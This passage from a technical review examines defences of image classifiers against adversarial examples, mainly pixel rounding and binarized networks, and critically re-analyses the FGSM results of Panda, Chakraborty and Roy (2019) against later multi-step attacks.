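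Even so, the bound is far too loose for a photograph. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values. With σ = 32 and a change of one unit per value, the bound for noise alone is 268,203/2,048, or about 131. A third of that is about 44, but a guarantee requires a bound below 0.5 because the margin can never exceed 1. The bound shrinks with the square of ε and reaches 0.5 at a change of about 0.1 units per value, consistent with the limit Zhang and Liang report. Since 8-bit files store only whole units, the guarantee does not cover any change an attacker could save in such a file.

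The measured results were much better than the guarantee. Zhang and Liang ran ten steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for random defences, averaged the gradient over 100 draws at each step. They used smooth stand-ins for all the rounding steps. The accuracies were:

| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 2-bit rounding | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
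| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then rounding | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Noise, then a smooth version of rounding | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |

Rounding to 2 bits added at most 4.4 points, as the calculation for evenly spread pixels suggests. At the smallest limit, noise accounted for nearly all of the gain, but at 2/255 and 4/255, rounding after the noise added another 16 to 18 points. Choosing the colours separately for each image also helped, since the smooth version was weaker with eight fixed colours and kept only 15.9% at 4/255.

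Zhang and Liang did not attack the rounding version directly, which weakens their test. They made adversarial examples for the smooth version and reused them against the rounding version, a method that had worked poorly against thermometer encoding. But the smooth version, which they attacked directly, did about as well as the rounding version.

The defence also did well against the three best attacks from a 2017 competition, averaging 72.4% accuracy at ε = 8/255. But 2-bit rounding alone averaged 64.0% in the same test, even though its accuracy was only 3.4% in the white-box test at ε = 4/255. The two tests used different networks, but they also used different attacks, and the competition attacks had not been designed for either defence.

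### Later tests of noise and rounding

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tests a defence that combines random noise with bit-depth reduction by attacking it with BPDA and averaged gradients on 100 ImageNet photographs. The noise made the attack harder but did not stop it. High-confidence adversarial examples needed an L2 distortion of less than 0.02 against the deterministic defences and more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the noise setting, against the randomized ones.

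*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) included the smooth version of Zhang and Liang's defence among eight ImageNet models. That version labelled 52.4% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 61.8% for bit-depth reduction and 78.0% for the undefended network. Zhang and Liang had reported a smaller drop in accuracy, from 97.1% to 92.7%, but they used weaker noise and photographs chosen to be easy for standard networks.

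Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were the most robust under white-box attacks. The randomized defences did better against attackers who can only query the model, because random answers make it hard to estimate a gradient or judge whether a small change has helped.

Rounding may work no better than other ways of disturbing an image against attackers who don't account for it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compares several such disturbances, applied after an attack tuned to make the smallest possible change. Each restored accuracy from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and the size of the disturbance mattered more than its kind. An attack that only just changes the label is easy to undo, and for some attacks, saving the image is enough.

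### What saving an image does to an attack

Many attack programs treat pixel values as continuous. They may raise a pixel from 150 to 150.4, which an 8-bit file stores as 150. Every pixel in an 8-bit photograph starts as a whole number, so saving it as 8-bit again undoes any change smaller than half a unit.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured how often this defeats an attack. They ran 20 public tools with their default settings and checked the adversarial examples again after converting them to whole-number pixels. Fourteen tools lost some of their success, and eight lost more than half. These are some of the results on 100 ImageNet photographs, though the networks differed between attacks:

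| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS, an early optimization attack | 100% | 77% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from queries | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 10% |

Rounding undid none of BIM's successes because BIM moves pixels in whole-number steps. Bu and colleagues also ran a different implementation of BIM, which searches between the original and the attacked image for the point where the label changes. Rounding undid 90% of its successes because the search had reduced the changes to fractions of a unit. FGSM on MNIST lost almost no successes, and it lost none when they changed ε from 0.3 (76.5 units) to 76/255 (76 units).

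Carlini and Wagner described the effect of rounding as slight, but Bu and colleagues found that repairing the rounded image pixel by pixel makes a real difference. In a separate test on MNIST, rounding reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 88%, and the repair restored it to 100%. But the repair has to use the network's gradients many times, which makes it hard to use in a black-box attack. Raising the confidence setting also helped the L2 version of the attack, but it required larger changes to the image.

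Storing images as 8-bit files is therefore no defence against an attacker who accounts for the rounding. The rounding does affect how researchers should measure attacks, and Bu and colleagues recommend counting only adversarial examples that still work when stored with whole-number pixel values.

They also built an attack that searches whole-number changes from the start. It needs only the classifier's probabilities, so a rounding step that blocks gradients would not block the search itself. The attack starts with five random perturbations and scores each by how close it comes to changing the label. It makes three new perturbations from the best two by redrawing the changes to a few pixels in each, using ranges narrowed to avoid values common among the worse perturbations. It then keeps the best five of the old and new perturbations and repeats.

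With changes of at most 10/255, this attack caused a wrong label on 99% of the ImageNet photographs and a label chosen by the attacker on 96%. It needed 4,746 queries on average for any wrong label and 12,740 for a chosen one. With changes of at most 32/255, it succeeded on all 100 photographs against the winning defence from the 2017 competition, which tries to remove adversarial noise with a trained network. Against an adversarially trained MNIST network from a public challenge, it succeeded on only 10.5% of 200 digits, the same rate as the best white-box attack listed at the time.

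## The experiments of Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, 2019

Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network withstands attacks better after retraining on rounded images. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, engineers at Purdue University, made training on rounded images the core of their defence. They posted their study in February 2019, and *IEEE Access* published a revised version in May. In their main result, a CIFAR-10 network trained on images with four levels per colour channel, without adversarial training, kept about 79% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit.

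Panda and colleagues wanted to show that the low precision engineers use to save memory and power also makes a network more secure.

### Unpopulated regions of the input space

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy treat every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, which gives 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. The training images occupy a tiny part of this space, but a classifier assigns a label to every point in it. The boundaries between classes therefore extend through vast regions that contain no training images.

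Panda and colleagues attribute the shape of these boundaries to the network being close to linear. Most of its operations are weighted sums, and the function that turns negative sums into zero leaves positive sums unchanged. A linear rule that fits the training images continues in the same direction beyond them. This lets the network label new photographs correctly, but it also produces labels in regions where training never corrected them. An adversarial perturbation moves an image away from the regions that contain training images and into an empty one that the network labels wrongly. In their example, a classifier labels a photograph "ship" with 92% confidence and a slightly altered copy "plane" with 91%.

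Adversarial training places training examples in the empty regions, while rounding removes most of the possible images. With 2 bits per colour value, the number of possible CIFAR-10 images falls from 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ to 2⁶¹⁴⁴. The remaining images are also further apart, because the smallest possible change to a rounded value is 64 steps instead of one. An attacker then needs a larger perturbation to change the rounded image at all, and some of the changes that remain possible do not cross a class boundary.

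Panda and colleagues expected a similar benefit from rounding the weights and activations. Binary values put jumps into an otherwise nearly linear function, and they argued that this further reduces the volume of untrained space. They present this reasoning as an intuition and illustrate it with a drawing, but do not prove it.

### Training on rounded images

Panda and colleagues take their rounding from feature squeezing but leave out its detector. They train the classifier on rounded images from the start, round every test image the same way, and accept whatever label the classifier gives. They argue that a network trained this way covers a smaller input space and has fewer chances to extrapolate badly.

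Guo and colleagues had also trained networks on transformed images, but assumed the attacker knew the weights and not the transformation. Panda and colleagues state that their attacker knows both.

For a pixel value I and a bit depth of δ, the general form of their rounding rule is:

I_δ = ⌊I / w⌋ · w + w/2, where w = 256 / 2^δ

Here w is the bin width, and the brackets stand for dropping the remainder. Each level lies in the middle of its bin:

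| Bit depth | Bin width | Levels | A pixel of 150 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8, 24, 40, …, 248 | 152 |
| 3 | 32 | 16, 48, 80, …, 240 | 144 |
| 2 | 64 | 32, 96, 160, 224 | 160 |

At 2 bits, pure black becomes a dark grey of 32 and pure white becomes a light grey of 224. Each of a colour pixel's three channels has four levels, which leaves 64 possible colours.

### Networks, training and attacks

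The study covers four datasets. CIFAR-100, the only one not described so far, contains images of the same size as CIFAR-10 in 100 classes. An epoch is one pass through the training images:

| Dataset | Network | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FCN2, with four hidden layers of 600 units | 10 |
| MNIST | FCN1, with four hidden layers of 6,144 units | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 20 for rounded inputs alone, 40 for comparisons with binarized networks |
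| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 164 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 90 at full precision, 50 when binarized |

Every unit in FCN1 and FCN2 receives all the activations of the previous layer. FCN1 has about 118 million weights and FCN2 about 1.6 million. This difference matters for the binarized networks. AlexNet and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Panda and colleagues used public code for the networks and kept its training settings.

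They attacked every network with white-box FGSM, using perturbation limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST. They left out black-box attacks because these are weaker, and reasoned that a network secure against white-box attacks is also secure against black-box ones at a similar limit.

For adversarial training, they used random-step FGSM (R-FGSM), which moves every pixel a small distance in a random direction before adding the FGSM perturbation:

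x′ = x + (ε/2) · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

With ε = 8/255, a pixel with value 100 first moves to 96 or 104 at random. The gradient step then moves it by 8 in the direction that raises the loss, so it ends at 88, 96, 104 or 112. The random step gives the network more varied examples to learn from. Panda and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 on MNIST, then tested each network at all three limits.

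### Results with rounded inputs

Coarser pixels lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but most of the loss came in the last step from 3 bits to 2:

| Bits per colour value | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after 20 epochs | 88.9% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 82.0% |

Panda and colleagues conclude that much of the detail in an 8-bit image is redundant for classification. They expected longer training to recover some of the accuracy lost at 2 bits, but kept the number of epochs fixed to make the comparison fair.

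Under FGSM, the 8-bit network's accuracy began to fall at a perturbation limit of 1/255. The networks with coarser pixels stayed accurate at larger limits. At 8/255 and 16/255, the 2-bit network was still about 79% accurate, three points below its clean accuracy. Panda and colleagues call this surprising, since the network had not been trained on adversarial examples. At 32/255, the accuracy of every network except the 2-bit one dropped below 10%.

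Adversarial training brought the 2-bit network's accuracy under attack to within half a point of its clean accuracy:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit pixels, adversarial training | 84.3% | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| 2-bit pixels, ordinary training | 82.0% | about 79% | about 79% |
| 2-bit pixels, adversarial training | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% |

Rounding alone beat adversarial training alone by about 17 points at a limit of 8/255 and 25 points at 16/255. Combining the two had less effect at 32/255, where accuracy fell to 43.9%.

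On MNIST, reducing the pixels to 4 or 3 bits made little difference, which Panda and colleagues attributed to the mostly black backgrounds. With 2 bits, the smaller network, FCN2, was nearly as accurate under attack at ε = 0.1 as on clean digits. When they added adversarial training, accuracy under attack was more than ten points higher with 2-bit pixels than with 8-bit pixels.

### Binarized networks with ordinary inputs

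Panda and colleagues then compared binarized networks with full-precision ones, which use 32 bits for each weight and activation. They tested both kinds with 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit pixels and without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 results after 40 epochs were:

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit pixels, full precision | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |
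| 8-bit pixels, binarized | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.9% | 38.6% |
| 4-bit pixels, full precision | 81.1% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 37.3% |
| 4-bit pixels, binarized | 81.9% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 36.8% |
| 2-bit pixels, full precision | 82.0% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 39.6% |
| 2-bit pixels, binarized | 81.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 36.7% |

The 8-bit full-precision network kept 47.1% accuracy at 32/255, whereas the one trained for 20 epochs had fallen below 10%. For MNIST, the table shows the larger network, FCN1:

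| MNIST | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit pixels, full precision | 98.2% | 75.9% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| 8-bit pixels, binarized | 97.1% | 89.4% | 56.1% | 33.6% |
| 4-bit pixels, full precision | 98.1% | 71.1% | 50.9% | 33.7% |
| 4-bit pixels, binarized | 96.4% | 88.9% | 76.7% | 58.7% |
| 2-bit pixels, full precision | 97.8% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| 2-bit pixels, binarized | 96.4% | 96.4% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

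With ordinary 8-bit pixels, binarizing FCN1 raised its accuracy by 13.5 points at ε = 0.1 and by 7.2 points at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the binarized AlexNet was less accurate than the full-precision one at all three values of ε. Panda and colleagues report that binarized networks are intrinsically robust to small perturbations, but that only those with enough capacity, meaning enough units and weights, withstand large ones.

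To find out why, they measured how strongly the first hidden layer responds to clean and attacked digits, using the L1 norm (the sum of the activations' absolute values). In full-precision networks, the norms for clean and attacked digits typically overlapped, which they attributed to small weights. They suspected that the larger weights of a binarized network, all +1 or −1, make it more sensitive to large perturbations. The same perturbation does shift a weighted sum ten times as far when the weights are ten times as large.

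Panda and colleagues admit that this analysis is "not very substantial from a mathematical standpoint", but it suggested adding units so that the activations cover a wider range and can accommodate larger shifts. They therefore enlarged the MNIST network from 600 to 6,144 units per layer. The enlarged binarized network was considerably more robust than its full-precision counterpart.

### Adversarial training of binarized networks

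Binarized networks were hard to train on adversarial examples. Panda and colleagues had to tune the learning rate and other settings carefully before the error came down. They adopt an explanation from Galloway and colleagues' *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2018), which is that binary weights are less "malleable" and cannot adjust to every variation in the adversarial examples. With 8-bit pixels, adversarial training gave these accuracies:

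| | Clean | ε = 8/255 (MNIST 0.1) | ε = 16/255 (MNIST 0.2) | ε = 32/255 (MNIST 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 82.7% | 72.2% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, binarized | 79.7% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| MNIST (FCN1), full precision | 98.0% | 84.8% | 71.0% | 61.7% |
| MNIST (FCN1), binarized | 96.9% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 65.8% |

The full-precision CIFAR-10 network in this comparison scored about ten points higher than the 8-bit network in the earlier adversarial-training results. That 8-bit network scored 62.2% and 53.6% at the two smaller limits.

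Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 8 to 11 points but lowered the binarized network's by 2 to 3 points. On MNIST, the binarized FCN1's accuracy did not improve at ε = 0.1 but rose from 33.6% to 65.8% at ε = 0.3. Panda and colleagues take this as further evidence for the capacity explanation, since a very large network can partly make up for its inflexible weights.

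### Rounding the inputs and the network together

The binarized network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 81.0% and 81.9% across input bit depths, while the full-precision network lost 4.5 points when its pixels went from 8 bits to 2. Panda and colleagues expected this, because a network with binary weights has too little flexibility to use the extra detail in an 8-bit image.

With rounded pixels, the binarized networks did better than the full-precision ones in most of the tests. On CIFAR-10 with 4-bit pixels, they led by 4.5 points at 8/255 and 7.2 points at 16/255. With 2-bit pixels, the lead was less than one point at both limits, and at 32/255 the full-precision networks were slightly ahead. The differences were much larger on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, the binarized network with 2-bit pixels kept 62.3% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for the full-precision one.

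Panda and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of combining the methods. The simpler one is that two stages of rounding increase the minimum change an attacker must make.

The other explanation involves the unpopulated regions. Binary weights limit how well a network can explore the space of images during training, so a small binarized network may leave more of that space untrained, which makes it more vulnerable. One solution is to enlarge the network. Another is to round the inputs, which shrinks the space enough for a smaller network to cover it, so a binarized network would need large capacity only when its inputs are precise.

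They also trained the binarized 2-bit networks on adversarial examples:

| Binarized, 2-bit pixels | Clean | ε = 8/255 (MNIST 0.1) | ε = 16/255 (MNIST 0.2) | ε = 32/255 (MNIST 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 81.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 78.4% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 30.5% |
| MNIST (FCN1), ordinary training | 96.4% | 96.4% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
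| MNIST (FCN1), adversarial training | 95.7% | 95.7% | 89.3% | 88.6% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy at every perturbation limit. On MNIST, it made no useful difference at ε = 0.1 but raised accuracy by more than 26 points at 0.2 and 0.3. Panda and colleagues conclude that a defender can skip adversarial training when both the pixels and the network are discretized and the perturbations are small. This would save considerable computation.

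### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

For the two larger tasks, Panda and colleagues replaced the binarized networks with XNOR networks. These also have one-bit weights and activations but add scaling factors, which improve accuracy on complex images. For ImageNet, they report top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

Networks with 2-bit pixels again lost little accuracy under FGSM. The table shows the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy at ε = 16/255, with the CIFAR-10 networks for comparison:

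| 2-bit pixels | Full precision | Binarized or XNOR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4 points | 1.6 points |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

The XNOR networks had smaller losses on both larger datasets. On ImageNet, they also started from a lower clean accuracy, which Panda and colleagues attribute to the networks' shorter training. With 8-bit pixels on CIFAR-100, the XNOR network was again more accurate under attack than the full-precision one.

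Rounding the pixels from 8 bits to 2 lowered a full-precision network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only about two points, compared with 6.9 points in the first CIFAR-10 experiment. Panda and colleagues argue that more complex datasets contain more redundant detail, so rounding removes less of the detail needed for classification. If so, the defence should reduce accuracy less on harder tasks.

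### The conclusions and the journal version

Panda and colleagues draw three conclusions from these experiments:

- Rounding the inputs to 2 bits greatly improves robustness in both binarized and full-precision networks. For small perturbations, it gives an accuracy similar to that of adversarial training with 8-bit inputs.
- Binarized networks are intrinsically more robust than full-precision ones, but adversarial training improves them only if they have enough capacity and the training is done carefully.
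- Rounding both the inputs and the network can match or beat an adversarially trained full-precision network, which makes it a cheaper alternative within a certain range of perturbations.

According to the February abstract, accuracy under attack with 2-bit inputs was only about 1–2% below clean accuracy on all four datasets. The abstract doesn't specify the type of attack, although all the results above come from FGSM. The study's closing summary does add that large perturbations and multi-step attacks, such as PGD, require adversarial training.

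In the abstract of the *IEEE Access* version, Panda and colleagues explicitly limit the claim of a 1–2% loss to single-step attacks and state that discretization alone "remains vulnerable to stronger multi-step attack scenarios". They now recommend combining it with adversarial training. The abstract gives no accuracy under multi-step attacks, with or without that training.

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) describe the 2019 result more broadly, as improved robustness "for a substantial range of perturbations", and do not mention the weakness to multi-step attacks. Their paper, *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, studies networks on analog hardware.

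## What the 2019 results can and cannot support

The experiments of Panda and colleagues support the narrow claim that a CIFAR-10 network trained on 2-bit pixels keeps nearly all its clean accuracy under a single FGSM step of up to 16/255, and that an MNIST network does so up to 0.1. They are also good evidence that a network can learn from four levels per colour channel, since the clean accuracies do not depend on any attack. Showing more broadly that rounding makes a network hard to fool would require testing with a stronger attack than FGSM. The published numbers also suggest that the FGSM test was weaker than it looks.

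### One step, a year after BPDA

Panda and colleagues posted their study a year after BPDA became public, but its 21 references do not include the work of Athalye and colleagues. The study cites two defences that BPDA had already broken, thermometer encoding and the input transformations of Guo and colleagues. It also cites the early version of the codebook study by Chen and colleagues, who attacked their own rounding with BPDA.

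Panda and colleagues do not explain how they computed a gradient through the rounding step. They cannot have used the exact gradient, because FGSM would then have left every image unchanged, but the accuracy of the full-precision 2-bit network fell to 39.6% at 32/255. They most likely took the gradient at the rounded image, as the identity version of BPDA does, so the direction of their single step may have been sound.

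The 2019 evaluation left out black-box attacks on the grounds that they are weaker. That reasoning fails when gradients are masked, as earlier results for thermometer encoding had shown, so a black-box test would have been a useful check. The 2-bit network's accuracy does not fall when the perturbation limit doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, which is one sign of masking.

Panda and colleagues argue that binarized networks are harder to attack because binary values make the boundaries between classes less smooth, and gradients of such boundaries are hard to compute. This is close to a description of gradient masking, and BPDA can supply a usable gradient in such cases.

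### Changes that start from the middle of a bin

A simple explanation for the flat accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255 is possible, but it is inferred from the published figures, and Panda and colleagues do not describe their procedure in enough detail to confirm it.

Suppose their program rounded each test image, added the FGSM perturbation to the rounded image, and rounded the sum again before the network classified it. After the first rounding, every value lies in the middle of its bin. A 2-bit bin is 64 units wide, so the nearest boundary is 32 units away, and the second rounding erases any smaller change. With a perturbation of 16/255, for example, a value of 160 becomes 176 and then 160 again. The network therefore receives the clean image, and the test measures clean accuracy again.

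This predicts where accuracy should fall. The table compares the prediction with the results for 2-bit pixels and ordinary training:

| Limit | Change in units of 1/255 | Change left after the second rounding | Full precision | Binarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0 | 0 | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8 | 0 | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 16 | 0 | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 32 | 64 upwards, 0 downwards | 39.6% | 36.7% |
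| MNIST, clean | 0 | 0 | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 25.5 | 0 | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 51 | 64 | 35.4% | 60.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 76.5 | 64 | 35.3% | 62.3% |

At 32/255, upward and downward changes differ in effect because a value exactly on a boundary belongs to the upper bin. On both datasets, accuracy falls at the first limit where a change survives discretization. In three of the four MNIST networks with 2-bit pixels, accuracy at 0.1 equals clean accuracy to the decimal. At limits of 0.2 and 0.3, MNIST values move by exactly one level, and the accuracies are nearly equal. The adversarially trained 2-bit networks also show this, with 84.7% and 85.4% at full precision and 89.3% and 88.6% when binarized.

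The results for finer rounding also fit. Half a bin is 16 units at 3 bits, 8 at 4 bits and 0.5 at 8 bits, so accuracy should start to fall at a smaller limit when rounding is finer. Panda and colleagues describe this pattern in their CIFAR-10 curves, with the 8-bit network already losing accuracy at 1/255. The 4-bit full-precision network drops from 81.1% to 53.8% at 8/255, the first limit that reaches a 4-bit boundary. On MNIST, 4-bit rounding would leave changes of 32, 48 and 80 units at the three limits, and accuracy falls from 71.1% to 50.9% to 33.7%.

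The inference also suggests another reason why 3-bit and 4-bit pixels helped so little on MNIST, besides the black backgrounds that Panda and colleagues cite. The smallest perturbation limit in their MNIST table is 25.5 units, which is more than half a bin at 3 bits but less than half a bin at 2 bits, so only the 2-bit network would have received unchanged digits.

Other ways of running the attack fit the CIFAR-10 results less well:

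| How the program might have run FGSM | Expected accuracy with 2-bit pixels |
|---|---|
| Uses the exact gradient through the rounding | Stays at the clean level at every limit |
| Changes the rounded image and does not round again | Falls from the smallest limits onwards |
| Changes the original image, then rounds | Falls at 8/255 and further at 16/255 |
| Changes the rounded image, then rounds again | Stays at the clean level up to 16/255, then drops suddenly |

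The last procedure matches the results best, but not perfectly. If rounding had erased every change, accuracy at 8/255 and 16/255 would equal clean accuracy, but the four CIFAR-10 networks with 2-bit pixels are 0.3 to 2.9 points below it. The MNIST accuracies at 0.2 and 0.3 would also be equal, but they differ by up to 1.6 points. Something else, perhaps a rescaling of the pixels, must have made a small difference.

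If the inference is right, the problem is separate from gradient masking. The attacker may have had a usable gradient, but the perturbation never reached the network. More steps would not have helped, because PGD confined to 16/255 around a rounded image cannot leave the bin. However, Panda and colleagues report in the abstract of the journal version that discretization alone is vulnerable to multi-step attacks, so they must have set up those attacks differently or allowed larger changes.

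At 32/255, where changes do get through, 2-bit pixels give no advantage in the tables. The 2-bit network is less accurate than its 8-bit counterpart in all four comparisons:

| CIFAR-10 at 32/255 | 8-bit pixels | 2-bit pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, ordinary training | 47.1% | 39.6% |
| Binarized, ordinary training | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Full precision, adversarial training | 45.5% | 43.9% |
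| Binarized, adversarial training | 35.3% | 30.5% |

Rounding can enlarge a change that crosses a boundary, in this case from 32 units to 64, and it can also reduce one. The full-precision MNIST networks show both effects. At a limit of 0.2, where rounding would enlarge a change from 51 to 64 units, the 2-bit network is three points less accurate than the 8-bit one. At 0.3, where rounding would reduce a change from 76.5 to 64, it is nine points more accurate. Among the binarized networks, however, the 2-bit one is more accurate at both limits.

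### An attacker with the original photograph

A real attacker has no reason to start from the middle of a bin. The defender rounds whatever image arrives, so the attacker can submit an ordinary 8-bit photograph whose values are spread across the bins. Take a pixel with an original value of 190, and add 8 to it:

| | Attack starts from the rounded image | Attack starts from the original image |
|---|---|---|
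| Starting value | 160 | 190 |
| After adding 8 | 168 | 198 |
| Value the network receives | 160 | 224 |

In an image whose values are evenly spread, 48 of the 256 possible values are close enough to a 2-bit boundary that a change of up to 8 can move them across it. In a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 576 of the 3,072 colour values. The attacker can choose separately whether to move each one across, which gives 2⁵⁷⁶ possible rounded images. An attacker who starts from the bin centres can produce only the clean rounded image. At 16/255, the number of movable values doubles to about 1,152.

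Many of those images may still receive the correct label. Finding one that doesn't calls for many steps of BPDA on the original pixels, with the perturbation limit measured from the original image. The 2019 tables don't include this test.

### Figures that disagree with each other

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile even if FGSM is accepted as the test. The most consequential case involves two sets of results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with full precision and 8-bit pixels. The table adds the corresponding network with ordinary training:

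| CIFAR-10, full precision, 8-bit pixels | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, in the comparison of bit depths | 84.3% | 62.2% | 53.6% | 45.5% |
| Adversarial training, in the comparison with binarized networks | 82.7% | 72.2% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training, 40 epochs | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |

The two adversarially trained rows differ by exactly 10.0 points at all three limits. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce that, so it is reasonable to suspect a copying or typing error. If the lower row were correct, adversarial training would also have reduced accuracy at 16/255 and 32/255, but Panda and colleagues write that it substantially improved full-precision networks. If the higher row is correct, the lead of 2-bit pixels over adversarial training shrinks from about 17 points to 7 at 8/255, and from about 25 to 15 at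 16/255.

The results for ordinary training also conflict. At 32/255, the networks with 8-bit and 4-bit pixels had adversarial accuracies below 10% when trained for 20 epochs, but 47.1% and 37.3% when trained for 40. Panda and colleagues mention no other difference between the two experiments. Longer training does not seem to have produced better networks, since clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 86.5% with 8-bit pixels and from 87.1% to 81.1% with 4-bit pixels. Some other setting probably changed too. This matters for the claim that coarse pixels help against large perturbations, because at 32/255 the 2-bit network is the most robust in the first experiment but less robust than the 8-bit network in the second.

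In some rows, accuracy rises when the attacker may change the input more. The full-precision 2-bit network goes from 79.1% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10, and the binarized one from 60.7% to 62.3% on MNIST. FGSM can do worse with a larger limit because it always takes the full step and may overshoot, whereas the strongest possible attack never would. The half-bin inference would explain why accuracy is so close at the two limits, but not the remaining difference.

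The conclusion that binarized networks are intrinsically more robust has mixed support. With 8-bit pixels on CIFAR-10, the binarized network has lower accuracy under attack than the full-precision one and also loses more of its clean accuracy. Its accuracy drops by 26.4, 35.6 and 42.9 points at the three limits, compared with 25.4, 31.3 and 39.4 for the full-precision network. Panda and colleagues found an advantage for the binarized network only up to 2/255. On MNIST, the smaller binarized network was less robust than its full-precision counterpart from 0.2 upwards. In their closing summary, Panda and colleagues call the general advantage slight.

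The headline loss of 1–2% is also a little optimistic. At 16/255 and without adversarial training, only the networks with one-bit weights and activations stayed within two points on all three colour datasets. The introduction to the February version gives a loss of less than 1% without adversarial training, but neither 2-bit network achieved this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 16/255.

### Rounded networks under a multi-step attack

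Chen and colleagues provide the closest comparison under a stronger attack. Besides their fitted codebooks, they tested evenly spaced levels in each colour channel, much like those of Panda and colleagues, and retrained CIFAR-10 networks on the rounded images. The attacks were the same as for the codebooks, with a limit of 2/255 for ordinary training and 8/255 for adversarial training:

| Levels per channel | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, 2/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, 8/255 |
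|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% | 87.65% | 47.18% |
| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% | 78.35% | 38.32% |

Chen and colleagues did not test four levels, the number in a 2-bit image. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack would probably lie between their 28% for eight levels and 46% for two. Panda and colleagues report about 79% for four levels, with a perturbation limit four times as large. Chen and colleagues' experiment is not a direct retest, since they used a different network and started from weights already trained on unrounded images. But those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, whereas the change of attack can.

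In the journal abstract, Panda and colleagues recommend combining discretization with adversarial training. Under BPDA, rounding to 8, 16 or 32 levels raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by less than two points, and rounding to two levels lowered it by seven. In the 2019 tables, the combination has 82.7% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255.

An accuracy of 79% at 16/255 would have been extraordinary in 2019. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences and found that adversarial training held up best on CIFAR-10, with 47% accuracy at about 8/255. Adversarially trained networks have since improved, so the 47% figure is out of date as a measure of the best accuracy in 2026. The 2-bit network cannot be ranked against current networks, because its published scores come from a single FGSM step and researchers now compare robust networks under sets of multi-step attacks such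 as AutoAttack.

### Later tests and citations

Bhattacharjee and Panda returned to pixel discretization in 2020, in a side experiment on simulated memristive crossbars. These analog chips compute weighted sums with electric currents, and their electrical imperfections distort the results. They attacked a VGG8 network for CIFAR-10, again using FGSM, with limits of 0.1 and 0.3.

Rounding the pixels did not reliably help. At 0.1, the network lost less accuracy with ordinary 8-bit pixels than with rounded ones. At 0.3, it lost the least with 4-bit pixels. Two-bit pixels lowered clean accuracy to 72.89% and made the network slightly less robust than 4-bit pixels did. Bhattacharjee and Panda conclude that discretization "does not necessarily help" on such hardware.

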